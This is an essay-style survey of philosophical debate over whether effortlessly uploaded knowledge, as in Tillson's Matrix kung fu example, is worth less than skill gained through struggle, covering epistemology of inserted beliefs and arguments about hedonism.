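# Are human values masochistic? Effortless knowledge uploads and learning by struggle

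## The thought experiment and the argument built on it

A knowledge upload is a hypothetical procedure that puts knowledge or a skill directly into a person's brain, quickly and without effort. The best-known example comes from the 1999 science-fiction film *The Matrix*, in which Neo learns kung fu through a cable in his skull. Philosophers use such cases to ask whether people value only the ability they gain by learning or also the work of gaining it. Many people feel that an uploaded skill would be worth less than the same skill gained through years of practice. If so, they seem to care about effort, perhaps even about suffering, and not only about having a pleasant life.

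The philosopher of education John Tillson gives the fullest treatment of the Matrix case in *Is Knowledge Insertion Desirable?*, where he calls the procedure Knowledge Insertion. In his version, Neo is a novice, a data package enters his mind, and a few seconds later he knows kung fu to a high standard. Learning it the ordinary way would have taken thousands of hours of guidance, study and practice over several years. Tillson stipulates that Neo can do kung fu reliably when he tries, confidently expects that he can, and takes the ability into account when he decides what to do.

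Uploads and ordinary teaching both change the brain, but in different ways. Tillson explains the difference using a distinction from Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer, who write on the ethics of moral enhancement. An indirect intervention, such as a lesson, changes the brain by working on a person's thoughts and behaviour. An upload is a direct intervention because it alters the brain first, and the new thoughts and behaviour follow.

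An upload also differs from relying on a device for answers, which Tillson calls cognitive outsourcing. Somebody who looks everything up in a database may have as much power as an expert and still know nothing. Hancock and Hancock, in *The Ergonomist* (2010), give the example of Polynesian navigators, who crossed long stretches of open sea using what they had learned about winds, waves and stars. A modern sailor with satellite positioning can make the same crossing without that knowledge, until the equipment fails. Neo is like the Polynesian navigator, because he can still fight after the cable is unplugged. Worries about shop clerks who cannot add up when the till breaks down are therefore about outsourcing and don't apply to uploads.

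Tillson compares Neo with a second master, Anthony, who trained in the traditional way. The two are equally strong, fast, resilient and inventive in attack, and under equal conditions each beats the other half the time. They differ only in how they acquired their skill. The question is whether Anthony's mastery is worth more than Neo's.

Tillson's answer depends on an analogy with mountain climbing. A climber who tries hard has done something of value whether or not she reaches the top (effort value). If she reaches it, her success is also valuable (accomplishment value). Being at the top is good too (state value), even for someone who got there by helicopter. Neo and Anthony have the same state value, but only Anthony has the effort value of working to learn kung fu and the accomplishment value of succeeding. Tillson allows that people might say Anthony "earned" his ability while Neo "cheated",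 and he grants that Neo may lose some grounds for self-respect.

But Tillson doesn't think the loss is large. He borrows an example from the philosopher J. Adam Carter: people admire the young Mozart, although his early playing showed no sign of long toil. And Neo can bring effort back into his life by trying to beat Anthony, for which he will have to work as hard as he can. Tillson concludes that an upload would usually be good for the person who received it. The Mozart example only partly supports this conclusion. It shows that people can admire a skill that took little effort, but they may still think hard work would have added something.

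### The argument

The common reaction in Anthony's favour can serve as the starting point of an argument about human values in general:

1. The upload and the training end in the same skill.
2. The upload involves less effort and suffering than the training.
3. Many people would still value the trained skill more.
4. So effort or suffering adds value.
5. So hedonic maximisation, which means aiming at the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, does not capture what people want.

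Premises 4 and 5 are also conclusions, since each depends on what comes before it. The word "masochistic" comes from the question. Strictly, it would apply only to a person who values suffering because it is suffering, and premise 4 is much weaker than that, since it refers to "effort or suffering".

People use several of the words in this argument loosely in everyday speech. Effort is the intensity of mental or physical work that a person puts into reaching a goal. Difficulty is how much a task demands. It belongs to the task, so a cryptic crossword is difficult even when nobody is trying to solve it, though some philosophers define difficulty by the effort a task takes. Suffering is experience that is unpleasant to whoever has it, and it can occur without effort, as with a toothache. Struggle is effort against resistance, usually with some frustration or failure, as when a learner driver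 keeps stalling at the same junction. It often includes suffering but need not.

A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, as most people think an evening with an old friend is. It has instrumental value if it is valuable because of what it leads to. Tillson's example is driving. Most people in Britain need about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of practice to learn, and they usually put in those 67 hours so they can get to places, not just for the sake of knowing how to drive.

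Hedonism can be a view about wellbeing or about motives. Hedonism about wellbeing is the view that only pleasure makes a life go well for the person living it, and only pain makes it go badly. A promotion, for example, improves someone's life exactly as much as it makes that life more pleasant or less painful. Psychological hedonism is the view that people ultimately want only pleasure and the absence of pain. A psychological hedonist would say that a father who gets up at three in the morning for a crying baby ultimately wants his own relief or satisfaction.

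### Where the argument could fail

Premise 1, that both routes end in the same skill, is true of Neo and Anthony because Tillson stipulates it. It is less clear whether any upload could achieve this, which the next section discusses. The doubt is strongest for things unlike kung fu, such as novels. In *What if we could upload books to our brains?*, Cathy O'Neil responds to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's suggestion that people will one day load *War and Peace* in moments. She thinks learning from a novel consists in responding to it emotionally and morally, and the same book is different for her at different ages, so she cannot see what a ready-made version would contain. She finds the lack of active participation creepy, though she would pay a monthly subscription to try it.

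Premise 2 holds mostly by definition, since a knowledge upload is effortless. But an upload could still be painful, and Tillson mentions, then sets aside, a version that is excruciating and leaves a person tired for a day. In June 1997, before the film came out, Abraham Moses Genen raised the subject of pain on a mailing list for extropians (people with high hopes of remaking human life through technology). He defended the "joy (and even pain)" of accumulating knowledge slowly, and asked whether knowledge was worth having without some effort. Eugene Leitl (1997) replied that pain and joy would be mere variables for people who could upload, and that the knowledge could arrive as slowly as anyone liked. This reply is a problem for anyone who thinks uploads are worse because they lack suffering, since a painful upload should then be better than a painless one. Effort can't be added in the same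 way, because it is something the learner does. The section on effort and suffering separates the two.

The evidence for premise 3, that many people would value the trained skill more, is partly indirect. *Magic Learning Pill* (Matusov, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews from 2001 to 2003 with 58 people in the United States, Russia and Brazil, recruited among friends, relatives, colleagues and acquaintances. The interviewers asked people to describe things they had learned, and then whether they would have taken a pill that gave them the same result at once. All but one would have taken it for at least some of their learning. Four would have taken it for everything, and the other 54 would have refused it for some. Leaving aside three learning experiences on which people were divided, the answers split evenly, with 121 for the pill and 121 against. The preference for learning the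 slow way was therefore widespread in this group, but for most people it covered only some of what they had learned.

Matusov and colleagues also asked a different question from the one about Neo and Anthony. They asked whether people would take the pill, and a person can refuse it without thinking the resulting skill would be worth any less. Many who refused spoke of fun, memories, or the people they had learned from. Only three refused it for learning they valued mainly for its result, and they come closest to premise 3. One of them, who had learned to do science, said she probably would not feel proud of an ability acquired immediately. Another participant, who had repeated a year of school, now thought the painful experience worth having, but said that at the time she would have taken the pill "with no hesitation". A single interview proves little, but this one raises the possibility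 that people come to value a struggle only after it is over. The section on experiments covers better-controlled evidence on this.

Tillson also questions how much trust the preference deserves. He imagines surgeons who trained for years and object when their juniors take the quick route. He suspects that envy or status quo bias might motivate them.

The argument takes its largest step at premise 4. If two skills are the same and people value one more, something in the skills' histories must explain the difference. But Anthony's years included more than effort and suffering. He also came to know his art gradually, presumably with teachers. Mind Matters (2021), a news site that published a critical reply to a magazine essay by Tillson, objects that a human life is a journey and that Neo "has merely been reprogrammed". This objection concerns the missing history as a whole, so someone could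 share it without caring how hard the journey was. Premise 4 requires showing that effort or suffering still makes a difference when everything else about the two histories is equal. The section on what learning has that an upload lacks examines the other candidates, and the section on difficulty and achievement gives the best case for effort itself. The section on goals that are good to pursue considers whether the value might lie in the pursuit.

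Premise 4 is also ambiguous. It can mean that people treat effort as adding value, or that effort really does add value. The first is a psychological claim that surveys and experiments can test directly. The second is an ethical claim, and people's reactions to Neo are at best evidence for it.

Premise 5 has the same gap. If people want effort for its own sake, psychological hedonism is false. Hedonism about wellbeing could still be true, because people may want things that do nothing to make their lives go better. The Philosopher's *A Closer Look at Nozick's Experience Machine* (2015) makes this point in defence of hedonism. A hedonist can also explain people's preference for training in terms of pleasure. Agheli's *An Intentionalist Refutation of the "Experience Machine" Debate* (2020) argues that directing effort at a real goal is itself a source of pleasure, so a machine that delivers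 the result without the effort leaves out some pleasure. On that account, the person who chooses to train may still be maximising pleasure. The section on hedonism weighs both replies.

### Earlier versions

Matusov and colleagues took their pill from "Profession", a 1950s short story by Isaac Asimov in which a future society has replaced education with a modification of people's brains. The modification can pass on only what somebody already knows, so the society relies for its inventions on a small elite who love to learn and whose brains do not take the modification predictably.

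The philosophical precedent for the knowledge upload is the "transformation machine" in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in the passage that teachers reprint as *The Experience Machine*. Nozick first describes the experience machine, which gives a person any experiences he likes while he floats in a tank. One of his objections to using it is that people want to be a certain sort of person, and a body in a tank is not brave, kind or clever. To meet this objection, he imagines the transformation machine, which turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be, provided that they remain themselves. A University of Notre Dame teaching page gives the example of becoming a highly talented doctor, which is very close to a knowledge upload.

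The difference from the experience machine matters for the argument about effort. A person in the machine only seems to write a novel or make a friend, so anyone who refuses to enter may be objecting to the illusion. The transformed doctor can really treat patients and Neo can really fight, so anyone who still has misgivings about them must have some other reason.

In his main text, Nozick does not condemn the transformation machine by itself. He says only that nobody would use it and then plug into the experience machine, and concludes from this that something matters besides what people experience and what they are like. He thinks the most disturbing thing about all such machines is "their living of our lives for us".

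Nozick discusses the worry about effort in a footnote. Some people, he says, would not use the transformation machine because using it seems like cheating. He answers that people would still have plenty to strive for after a single use, since the new and better person would face new obstacles. He also asks whether the higher starting point would be any less earned than one that comes from genes and early childhood. Tillson's appeal to Mozart, more than forty years later, rests on the same thought. Nozick is more troubled by a machine that people could use as often as they wished. They could then meet every challenge by turning themselves into someone who found it easy, and he wonders whether there would be anything left for them to do.

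## Whether an uploaded skill is the same as a learned one

The argument about effort assumes that the upload and the training produce the same skill. If the upload produces a lesser skill, people have an ordinary reason to prefer the training, and their preference isn't evidence that they value effort or suffering.

The upload does give less of one kind of knowledge. Tillson (2018), in *Might Knowledge Be Insertable?*, distinguishes knowing the streets of London, knowing the names of all the streets, and knowing one's way around the city. Knowing the streets themselves means being acquainted with them, which requires having been there. A surgeon might insert a false memory of walking down a street, but the person still would not have walked there. Anthony knows his teachers in this sense, but Neo doesn't, and an upload could not change that. The dispute is about propositional knowledge (knowing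 that something is so) and know-how.

### Is inserted knowledge a coherent idea?

Tillson's paper belongs to a debate in the journal *Educational Theory*, in which David Aldridge, another philosopher of education, argued that the idea of inserting knowledge is incoherent. Tillson proposes that we have reason to think a case is possible if people seem able to imagine it, it stands up to criticism, and somebody can describe in plausible detail how it would work. A later objection could remove that reason.

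Tillson bases the details of his example on neurosurgery. What a person knows depends partly on how her neurons are connected, so a surgeon who understood the connections well enough could change what she knows. Tillson admits that some versions would benefit no one. Replacing a student's whole brain with the one she would have had after three years at university would kill her and leave a copy. He therefore imagines smaller, gradual changes that add the knowledge without false memories of lectures.

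The changes could not be too small, however. Tillson discusses an example from Daniel Dennett in which a surgeon gives Tom, an only child, the belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. If Tom is rational, he will drop the belief as soon as someone asks him about his brother. If he keeps asserting it while also saying he is an only child, he is too irrational to count as believing it. Inserted knowledge must therefore fit with a person's other beliefs, and it must also connect with her feelings. Tillson cites patients of the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio whose brain damage left their memory and intelligence intact but disrupted the bodily feelings that normally guide decisions. They could recognise the best course of action and still fail to take it.

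In *Cheating Education and the Insertion of Knowledge*, Aldridge (2018) objects that advocates of uploads treat knowing as possessing an inner representation, when it rests on a background of practical understanding. Someone who knows that a kettle has boiled, for instance, also knows her way around kitchens. *Cheating Education*, Tillson and Aldridge's introduction to the debate, also reports Aldridge's stronger claim that being a knower can't be separated from the history through which a person came to know.

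The point about background makes uploads harder to build but not incoherent. Anthony's practical understanding must depend on the state of his brain and body at the end of his training, and a surgeon could in principle reproduce that too. The claim about history is more serious because, if true, no upload could produce knowledge, however much it included.

Tillson considers Donald Davidson's well-known argument for a claim of this kind. In Davidson's thought experiment, lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact physical replica. The replica walks home and greets his friends. Davidson denies that it recognises them, since it has never met them, or that it means anything by the word "house", since it never learned the word. Tillson replies that if the replica watched a film of its own creation and seemed upset, it would be pedantic to deny that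 it was upset, or as good as upset. In the same way, he thinks, the replica as good as knows. Even if Davidson is right, his argument does little to weaken the Matrix case. Neo has spent his life among fists, floors and other people, so his thoughts about them have a normal history. Davidson also allows that the replica could acquire meaning and thought over time by interacting with the world.

In *Is Knowledge Insertion Desirable?*, Tillson also says it is peculiar for critics to call knowledge insertion incoherent and then add that it would be undesirable if it were coherent. To judge that something would be bad, a person must have some idea of what it would be. He takes people's readiness to debate whether uploads are desirable as a sign that uploads are conceivable.

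This is weaker evidence than he suggests. One of his own examples of an incoherent scenario is travelling back in time and killing one's parents before one's birth, yet most people would still call this a terrible thing to do. Aldridge can also avoid the charge of inconsistency. He calls the insertion of knowledge incoherent, but he thinks the harm lies in treating education as the insertion of information, a habit he believes is already widespread.

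### Whether the route matters to knowledge

A surgeon who can insert true beliefs might still be unable to insert knowledge, because a true belief can be just a lucky guess. The standard example of a true belief produced by an implant is from Keith Lehrer's *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), and Howard Sankey's *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* (2022) quotes it in full. A surgeon puts a small device into the head of a man called Mr Truetemp. The device combines an accurate thermometer with a computer that produces thoughts, so when the temperature is 104 degrees, he thinks that it is and accepts this without reflection. He has no idea that the device exists, and although he is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, he never checks a thermometer. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp has correct information but not knowledge, because he has no idea whether his thoughts about the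 temperature are reliable.

Lehrer was arguing against process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Truetemp's beliefs about the temperature come from such a process, so if he doesn't know the temperature, knowledge must require more than reliability.

The implant itself does not seem to be the problem. Ben Bayer's *Belief Ownership without Authorship* compares Truetemp with Laurence BonJour's Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has had no surgery. Norman has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it, yet he finds himself believing that the president is in New York. BonJour thinks it would be irrational for him to accept this. Alvin Plantinga's diagnosis of Truetemp, quoted in *Plantinga's Curious Reply to Lehrer's "Truetemp" Counterexample* on the philosophy blog exapologist (2010), also concerns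 what the man believes about himself. Truetemp presumably thinks he is built like other people, and he knows that they can't sense the exact temperature, so he has good reason to doubt his thoughts about it.

Neo is in a better position than Truetemp because he knows about the cable and can test what it gave him. Tillson uses this difference to answer the objection that surgeons could insert beliefs but not justification. People often know things because a source they trust has told them. If Neo already trusts the supplier of the data package and knows that a belief came from that supplier, he has the same kind of reason for the belief as someone who read it in a good encyclopaedia.

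Philosophers also disagree about how much the Truetemp case proves. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, found that people's verdicts on it changed with the cases they had read beforehand. Those who first read a clear example of knowledge were less willing to say that Truetemp knows. James Beebe (2004), in *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties*, argues that Lehrer leaves too much out. People who actually gain a new sense go through a long period of adaptation, and a working tempucomp would have to come with all the brain changes that adaptation produces. Beebe thinks the case no longer counts clearly against reliabilism once these details are filled in.

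Virtue epistemologists have a different explanation of what Truetemp lacks. They hold that a person knows something when she believes the truth because of her own ability. Ernest Sosa gives the example of an archer, whose skilful shot is a full success only if it hits the target because of her skill. If one gust of wind blows the shot off course and another blows it back, it hits by luck. John Greco similarly treats knowledge as true belief for which the knower deserves credit. Truetemp gets the temperature right, but most of the credit seems to belong to the surgeon.

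Sankey adds that an archer acquires her skill through instruction and long practice, whereas Truetemp has never practised detecting the temperature. If knowledge required practice, Neo would lack it too. But the abilities that Sankey says virtue epistemologists recognise include sight and memory, which people have by nature. A child who sees that it is raining knows it is, although nobody trained her to see. Practice is one way to get an ability, but the credit view requires only that the ability be the person's own.

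Ordinary testimony raises a problem for the credit view. In Jennifer Lackey's example, a visitor who has just arrived in Chicago asks the first adult he meets for directions to the Sears Tower and gets excellent ones. He now knows the way, but the resident deserves most of the credit. Greco replies that people can share credit. A footballer who taps in a brilliant pass still deserves credit for the goal, even though the pass was harder. If such a small contribution is enough for knowledge, a person who sensibly chooses a reliable upload may also contribute enough.

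The philosopher J. Adam Carter disagrees. According to Tweedt's (2022) review of his book *Autonomous knowledge*, Carter thinks knowledge requires autonomy in addition to justified true belief. In his example, the psychological twins Ann and Beth both believe that Tiro was Cicero's scribe, Ann because she read it in a book and Beth because scientists brainwashed her. Carter thinks only Ann knows it. He considers a belief non-autonomous if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed her own cognitive abilities and, because of this, cannot easily give it up.

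This definition seems to allow many uploads. If Neo would abandon an inserted belief when he met good evidence against it, the belief counts as autonomous. Yet Carter also says that Truetemp would lack knowledge even if he had consented to the implant, or if the device had reorganised his whole way of thinking. Tweedt argues that these claims conflict, because a device could reorganise someone's mind so that he gave up beliefs whenever the evidence required it. He suggests that Carter drop the condition about giving beliefs up easily and rely only on the belief's history.

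In *Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement* (2017), Carter argues that an enhancement threatens a person's control over her own thinking when it is poorly integrated with the rest of her mind. His contribution to the *Educational Theory* debate, *Autonomy, Cognitive Offloading, and Education* (2018), argues that offloading mental tasks to devices can take away people's "freedom to achieve" intellectual goods through their own abilities. But he doesn't think people should keep every ability they could hand over. In *Brainpower*, a blog post, he points out that hardly anyone misses the skills of the Roman memory workers who recited whole books of poetry on demand.

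Even if Carter is right that knowledge needs the right sort of history, that history need not involve much work. Ann only read a sentence, and the visitor to Chicago only asked a question. These theories could therefore show that an upload falls short of knowledge without supporting the idea that effort is valuable.

### The coffee machine

Even if the cable gives Neo true beliefs that fall short of knowledge, he is not necessarily worse off than someone who knows. Linda Zagzebski's *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good* (2003) explains why with an analogy. A reliable coffee machine is worth having because it tends to make good coffee, but a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine.

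Zagzebski objects that reliabilism has trouble explaining why knowledge is better than true belief. If reliability matters only because it tends to produce true beliefs, then a belief that is already true gains nothing from having come from a reliable source. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of truth swamps any value reliability might have added.

The same reasoning applies to Neo and Anthony. If training is valuable only because it reliably produces good fighters, Anthony's training cannot make his skill worth more than Neo's once both have it.

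One answer to the swamping problem is that knowledge lasts better than true belief. Plato suggested in the *Meno* that a person with a mere true opinion about the road to Larissa will reach the town, but may lose that opinion more easily than they would lose knowledge of the way. Tillson similarly points out that he may be right that a cat is on the mat now, but will soon be wrong unless he keeps looking. This is a reason to want knowledge, but it is a reason to prefer training only if uploaded knowledge is harder to keep up to date. Neo can keep his up to date by using his eyes and fighting, as Anthony does.

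Zagzebski responds by rejecting the comparison between believers and machines. She thinks that forming a belief is more like performing an act, and that a person deserves credit for reaching the truth from a good motive. Carter likewise holds that autonomous beliefs have extra value because they are the believer's own. On both accounts, a belief's history can add to its worth.

This has some support outside epistemology. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen give the example of a dress that people value for its own sake because it belonged to Princess Diana, though an exact copy would be just as warm. A thing's history can apparently contribute to its final value, so the coffee analogy does not prove that Anthony's training adds nothing. It shows that any added value cannot come merely from the training's reliability at producing skill.

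### Could someone upload a proof?

Understanding may be harder to upload than knowledge. In *The Nature and Value of Knowledge* (2010), written with Alan Millar and Adrian Haddock, Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a father who tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy now knows why it burned down, but if he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, he does not understand why. Pritchard concludes that understanding is always a cognitive achievement, meaning a success owed to one's own cognitive ability, and that knowledge sometimes isn't. Unlike Gwen Bradford, he does not require the process behind an achievement to be difficult.

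Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers starts with any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds one. The result must be divisible by some prime, but dividing it by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so every finite list is missing a prime. A student could believe every line of this because her teacher told her, and still not see why it works. She might think, for example, that the new number must itself be prime. But multiplying the primes from 2 to 13 and adding one gives 30,031, which is 59 times 509. Someone who understands the proof sees that this doesn't refute it, because 59 was not on the list.

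An upload of only the proof's sentences would leave its recipient in the student's position. A better one would give her the ability to explain each step, answer the worry about 30,031, and use the same trick elsewhere. When she next went through the proof, she would see for herself why it worked. On Pritchard's account, seeing this could be an achievement of hers if the ability were now her own, but having the ability would not be, since it came from the surgeon. Even if no one had ever shown her the proof, an upload could not make it true that she had once discovered it.

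Tillson also mentions the philosopher of education Michael Hand's view that part of understanding the facts and stories in a curriculum is feeling their interest, injustice or tragedy. Tillson thinks that someone who reasoned well about the Holocaust and answered every question correctly, but regarded it with detachment, would have a serious gap in their understanding. An upload would therefore have to supply the feeling as well as the information. He doesn't think this is impossible, but a file of information alone, however large, would fall short of what a good history student acquires.

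### What practice leaves behind

Some of what Anthony gained from his training is physical. Tillson notes, following Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, that someone can know how to do something without being able to do it, as with a pianist who has lost the use of a hand but still knows how to play. If Neo received only the know-how, his untrained body might be too slow or weak to use it well. His timing would also suffer if the data package were made for someone with longer arms. Tillson answers that Neo could have strength and speed inserted as well.

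Practice also improves judgement. A fighter with years of experience has been wrong many times, and she has some idea of when to trust her first impression. Hancock and Hancock, in *The Ergonomist*, argue that transferring coded procedures into a computer or a brain is not enough to create an expert, because an expert must also understand what she is working with. Their example is Trinity in *The Matrix*, who learns to fly a helicopter in moments. A real pilot would also need to recognise when that particular helicopter was behaving oddly.

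Carter discusses a more extreme case, in which a chip makes somebody play a particular chess move without knowing why. Carter denies that this person knows how to make the move. But according to Tweedt, he accepts that someone who had an implant from birth could have know-how, because she would have had time to learn where it misfires and compensate. Someone with a recent implant could eventually acquire know-how too. On this view, Neo does not know kung fu right after the upload, but he might after enough sparring.

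Tweedt objects that learning to correct for misfires sounds like improving a skill, and that Carter has therefore not shown that autonomy is a separate requirement. Two other critics focus on people without implants. Robertson (2024), in *A Problem for Autonomous Know-How*, argues that Carter requires people to have some grasp of how they produce their actions, which may be too much to ask of less sophisticated agents. Andrada thinks Carter is inconsistent in applying his condition only to enhanced abilities, and argues that all know-how needs autonomy, though of a kind that young children can have. It is difficult to find a requirement that excludes Neo without also excluding a toddler who has just learned to walk.

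Most of these gaps would appear only if the upload were poor. A surgeon who could copy Anthony's reflexes could also copy his caution, his sense of distance and his habit of checking a first impression, and Tillson assumes that all of this is copied. Neo still wouldn't share Anthony's past or have met his teachers. On a strict historical theory, he may therefore not count as knowing everything Anthony knows, even though he can do everything Anthony can do.

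Interviewers offered people a learning pill that would give the same result as their actual learning, but some may have imagined a shallower kind of skill. Even so, the interviews suggest that much of the preference for learning remains when the results are identical, though it rarely does when people care mainly about the result.

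## What learning has that an upload lacks

Even if the upload works as well as Tillson stipulates, so that Neo can do everything Anthony can, only Anthony has spent years learning. Much of *Is Knowledge Insertion Desirable?* lists ways those years might have been valuable to Anthony himself. Tillson deals only briefly with whether uploads would be fair to other people, or whether anyone could have a duty to use them.

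### Trying, succeeding and being at the top

In Tillson's mountain example, effort value, accomplishment value and state value can occur separately. A climber who turns back just below the summit has only the effort value, which people acknowledge when they say "at least you tried". A brilliant climber who reaches the top with hardly any effort has still accomplished something. Tillson thinks that trying, succeeding and being at the top can each justify respect and self-respect. He also values effort that leads to success, which he calls achievement, following Gwen Bradford. The next section explains her theory.

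He then divides state value into competence and prowess. Competence is being able to do something, while prowess is being reliably much better at it than other people. In 1905 Zoltán Halmay swam the 100 metres freestyle in 1 minute 5.8 seconds, and in 2009 César Cielo swam it in 46.91 seconds. A swimmer who matched Halmay's time today would be as competent as he was, but few people would admire her for it.

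If everyone used the same upload, its first users would stay just as competent but lose their prowess. Neo is a formidable fighter while only he has the data package, but he is no longer remarkable once his neighbours have it too. Tillson therefore considers competence the more secure good. Someone who can run fast enough to escape danger depends less on other people's help, even if everyone else can run faster.

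Prowess doesn't require hardship, as the young Mozart shows. Tillson adds that people are less impressed by a dedicated sprinter who runs a personal best in an Olympic final than by a more talented, less dedicated one who beats him comfortably. Prizes, he notes, go to winners, not to those who tried hardest. But this may show only that races measure speed. Many schools grade attainment from A down and effort from 1 down, and people often regard A1 as the best result. Tillson suggests that A4 is better, because the pupil reached the highest standard with the least exertion, though he admits the work may have been too easy for her.

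Spectators sometimes care where athletic ability comes from. At the 2017 World Championships in London, fans booed when Justin Gatlin, who had twice tested positive for banned substances, beat Usain Bolt over 100 metres. The philosopher Michael Sandel argues that people should appreciate talents as gifts and prefer them to artificial abilities. Tillson thinks the crowd may have objected only to Gatlin's breaking the rules of his sport, in which case they would have no reason to boo an upload that no rule forbade. Either way, the incident is weak evidence about whether spectators value effort, since Bolt was famous for his natural gift.

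### Side benefits, projects and teachers

Learning a skill often teaches people other things too. Someone who takes up the flute, for example, may learn to persevere. Tillson replies that if people can name the side benefit in advance, the supplier can add it to the data package, and if they can't, they have no reason to expect it from the flute in particular.

The second half of this reply is too quick, because a person can reasonably expect an activity to teach her something without knowing what. Tillson says, for example, that watching *Romeo and Juliet* fairly reliably gives people something of educational value, although what they gain varies. Still, these benefits only give us a reason to value effort as a means.

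The play also raises the question of whether education is valuable only for its results. Tillson quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein, who asked whether a syringe that produced the effects of a picture would do just as well as the picture. Most people would say no, and Tillson agrees that watching the play matters at least as much as its lasting effects. People learning to drive usually want only the result, though a man might want his father to teach him because his grandfather taught his father. But personal involvement matters only up to a point. It may be better for a parent with dementia to be fed by her own child than by a stranger who would do it slightly better, but not if the child can barely feed her.

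Uploads might also take away some of the projects that give people a reason to live, which the philosopher Bernard Williams called ground projects. If nobody ever fell ill, nobody could devote a life to nursing. If everyone used uploads, nobody could devote a life to patient study or to teaching, and students would lose the moment when something difficult finally makes sense. Tillson counts these as real losses. But he points out that people already do many things without practical need, such as eating when they aren't hungry. Some would still learn the old way and be proud of their more modest skills, and others would take up projects that had been beyond them. He thinks it entirely possible that using an excellent skill is more worthwhile than painfully acquiring one. His reply works better for learners, who can refuse the upload, than for teachers, who would still need pupils.

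The bond between teacher and learner may be good in itself, as the bond between parent and child is. Tillson answers that people can find equally good relationships elsewhere. He thinks it was more valuable for John Lennon and Paul McCartney to write songs together than it would have been for McCartney to teach a novice Lennon the guitar. He may be right, but a good friendship doesn't fully make up for never having had a parent, and if guidance from a teacher is a distinct good, working with an equal may not replace it either. Anyone who prefers Anthony's history for this reason need not value effort, since an easy lesson from a kind teacher would provide the same good.

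Learning also gives people time to change their minds. A medical student who finds that the work is making her callous can stop after a year. Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer worry that people whose brains are altered directly can't accept some changes and reject others as they go along. They recommend thinking carefully beforehand and perhaps making only a few small, well-aimed changes. Tillson adds that an upload could include information about what had happened, so that nobody woke up confused. The student still wouldn't have a year to reconsider, though an upload she could later remove would come closer to giving her that chance.

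The last loss Tillson considers is childhood. He agrees that children may be better off not knowing some things, such as the horrors of the world, but says this is a reason to keep them from learning those things by any means, including lessons. He also says that an upload can be desirable without anyone being entitled to force it on a child. Neither point settles what childhood would be like if a six-year-old could have her whole schooling in an afternoon. Tillson acknowledges that a satisfying answer would need much more space than he gives it.

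### Whether Neo can get effort back

For the argument about human values, the most important loss is that of effort and achievement. Tillson's main reply is that Neo can regain both by fighting Anthony, which he could not have attempted as a novice. Similarly, a doctor who uploads everything known about a disease can work as hard as she likes to find a cure.

This is a good reply if Neo uses the cable once. It is less clear that it works if he can upload every later skill too, the kind of unlimited use that worried Nozick about his transformation machine. If Neo gets tired of losing half his fights and uploads a better technique, Anthony can upload it too, and they are even again. No upload can make both of them win, so contests between equals would remain hard however good uploads became. Work that nobody yet knows how to do would also remain hard if real uploads, like those in Asimov's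 story, could pass on only existing knowledge.

If uploads are unlimited, Tillson's reply covers much less of ordinary life than his example of two kung fu masters suggests, because most of the things people work at are neither contests nor discoveries. An amateur pianist may spend a winter on a Chopin nocturne that thousands of people can already play. If she uploads the ability to play it, she can look for a harder piece, but she could upload that one too. Eventually she would have to compete with other pianists or write her own music, and she may not want to do either. She could also refuse the upload and practise anyway, as a walker might climb a hill that has a cable car. The section on goals that are good to pursue discusses such chosen obstacles.

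Tillson also thinks that, even without new challenges, losing the effort, achievement and companionship of learning would hardly matter to someone who had enough of these goods over her life as a whole, or in some part of it. A retired engineer who worked hard for forty years could upload Italian before a holiday and lose nothing important. This seems right, but it does not apply to a child who uploads everything from the start, and Tillson does not say how much effort is enough.

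Tillson favours uploads mainly because he thinks the time and ability people gained would let them find new achievements and relationships, which would usually outweigh what they lost.

### When the journey adds little

Learning to drive shows how this exchange could work. Call the value of each of a typical learner's 67 hours of effort *e*, and the value of having succeeded through her own work *p*. If she uploads the skill, she has 67 hours for something else, each worth *r*. Her ability to drive is the same either way, so the upload is better for her if

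67*r* > 67*e* + *p*.

If she spends the time saved by the upload watching television, she may end up worse off. But if she uses it to learn to swim, and the lessons take as much effort and end in as worthwhile a success, she gets back everything she gave up by uploading, and she can swim as well as drive. So a person who values effort has little reason to spend it on driving in particular, provided something else is worth working at.

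The case for the upload is stronger still when other people need the skill. Tillson gives the example of a surgeon. If training takes ten years and the surgeon could otherwise have performed 150 operations a year, an upload would let her help another 1,500 patients. Tillson thinks surgeons might have a duty to update their skills this way, whereas skateboarders would have no comparable duty to upload a new trick, even if many people enjoyed watching it. The surgeon's effort may still have value to her, but that value is small beside her patients' needs.

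In *Enhancements, easy shortcuts, and the richness of human activities*, Schermer (2008) argues that the complaint about easy shortcuts is not generally valid as an argument against enhancement. But she thinks people should judge an enhancement by its contribution to intrinsically worthwhile activities as well as by its efficiency. By that standard, an upload could be a good idea for the surgeon but a bad one for the amateur pianist.

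In some cases the effort of learning may have no value. Tillson imagines climbers who are physically unable to reach the top, and says that their attempts are more tragic than valuable. A helicopter would get them there, and they would miss nothing by not having tried. The same could apply to children who, because of how their brains work, are unable to understand that objects still exist when out of sight, or that other people can have false beliefs. An upload would be a treatment for these children, who have no ordinary way to learn these things.

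Tillson qualifies this in a footnote about Descartes. The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks humans cannot understand how consciousness relates to the physical world. If McGinn is right, Descartes could never have explained it, yet his efforts do not seem worthless, because it was reasonable for him to try. It is not reasonable for Tillson's climbers to try, since anyone can see that they will fail. Effort seems to get its value partly from a reasonable hope of success. This counts against strict masochism, because hopeless climbing can hurt as much as climbing that might succeed.

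Tillson also thinks uploads would be a great relief to the many pupils for whom school is a series of demoralising failures. Unlike the climbers, some of them could presumably learn with better teaching. And even the climbers might prefer not to take the helicopter. Tillson suggests they could ask instead for stronger bodies, which would let them reach the top if they worked at it.

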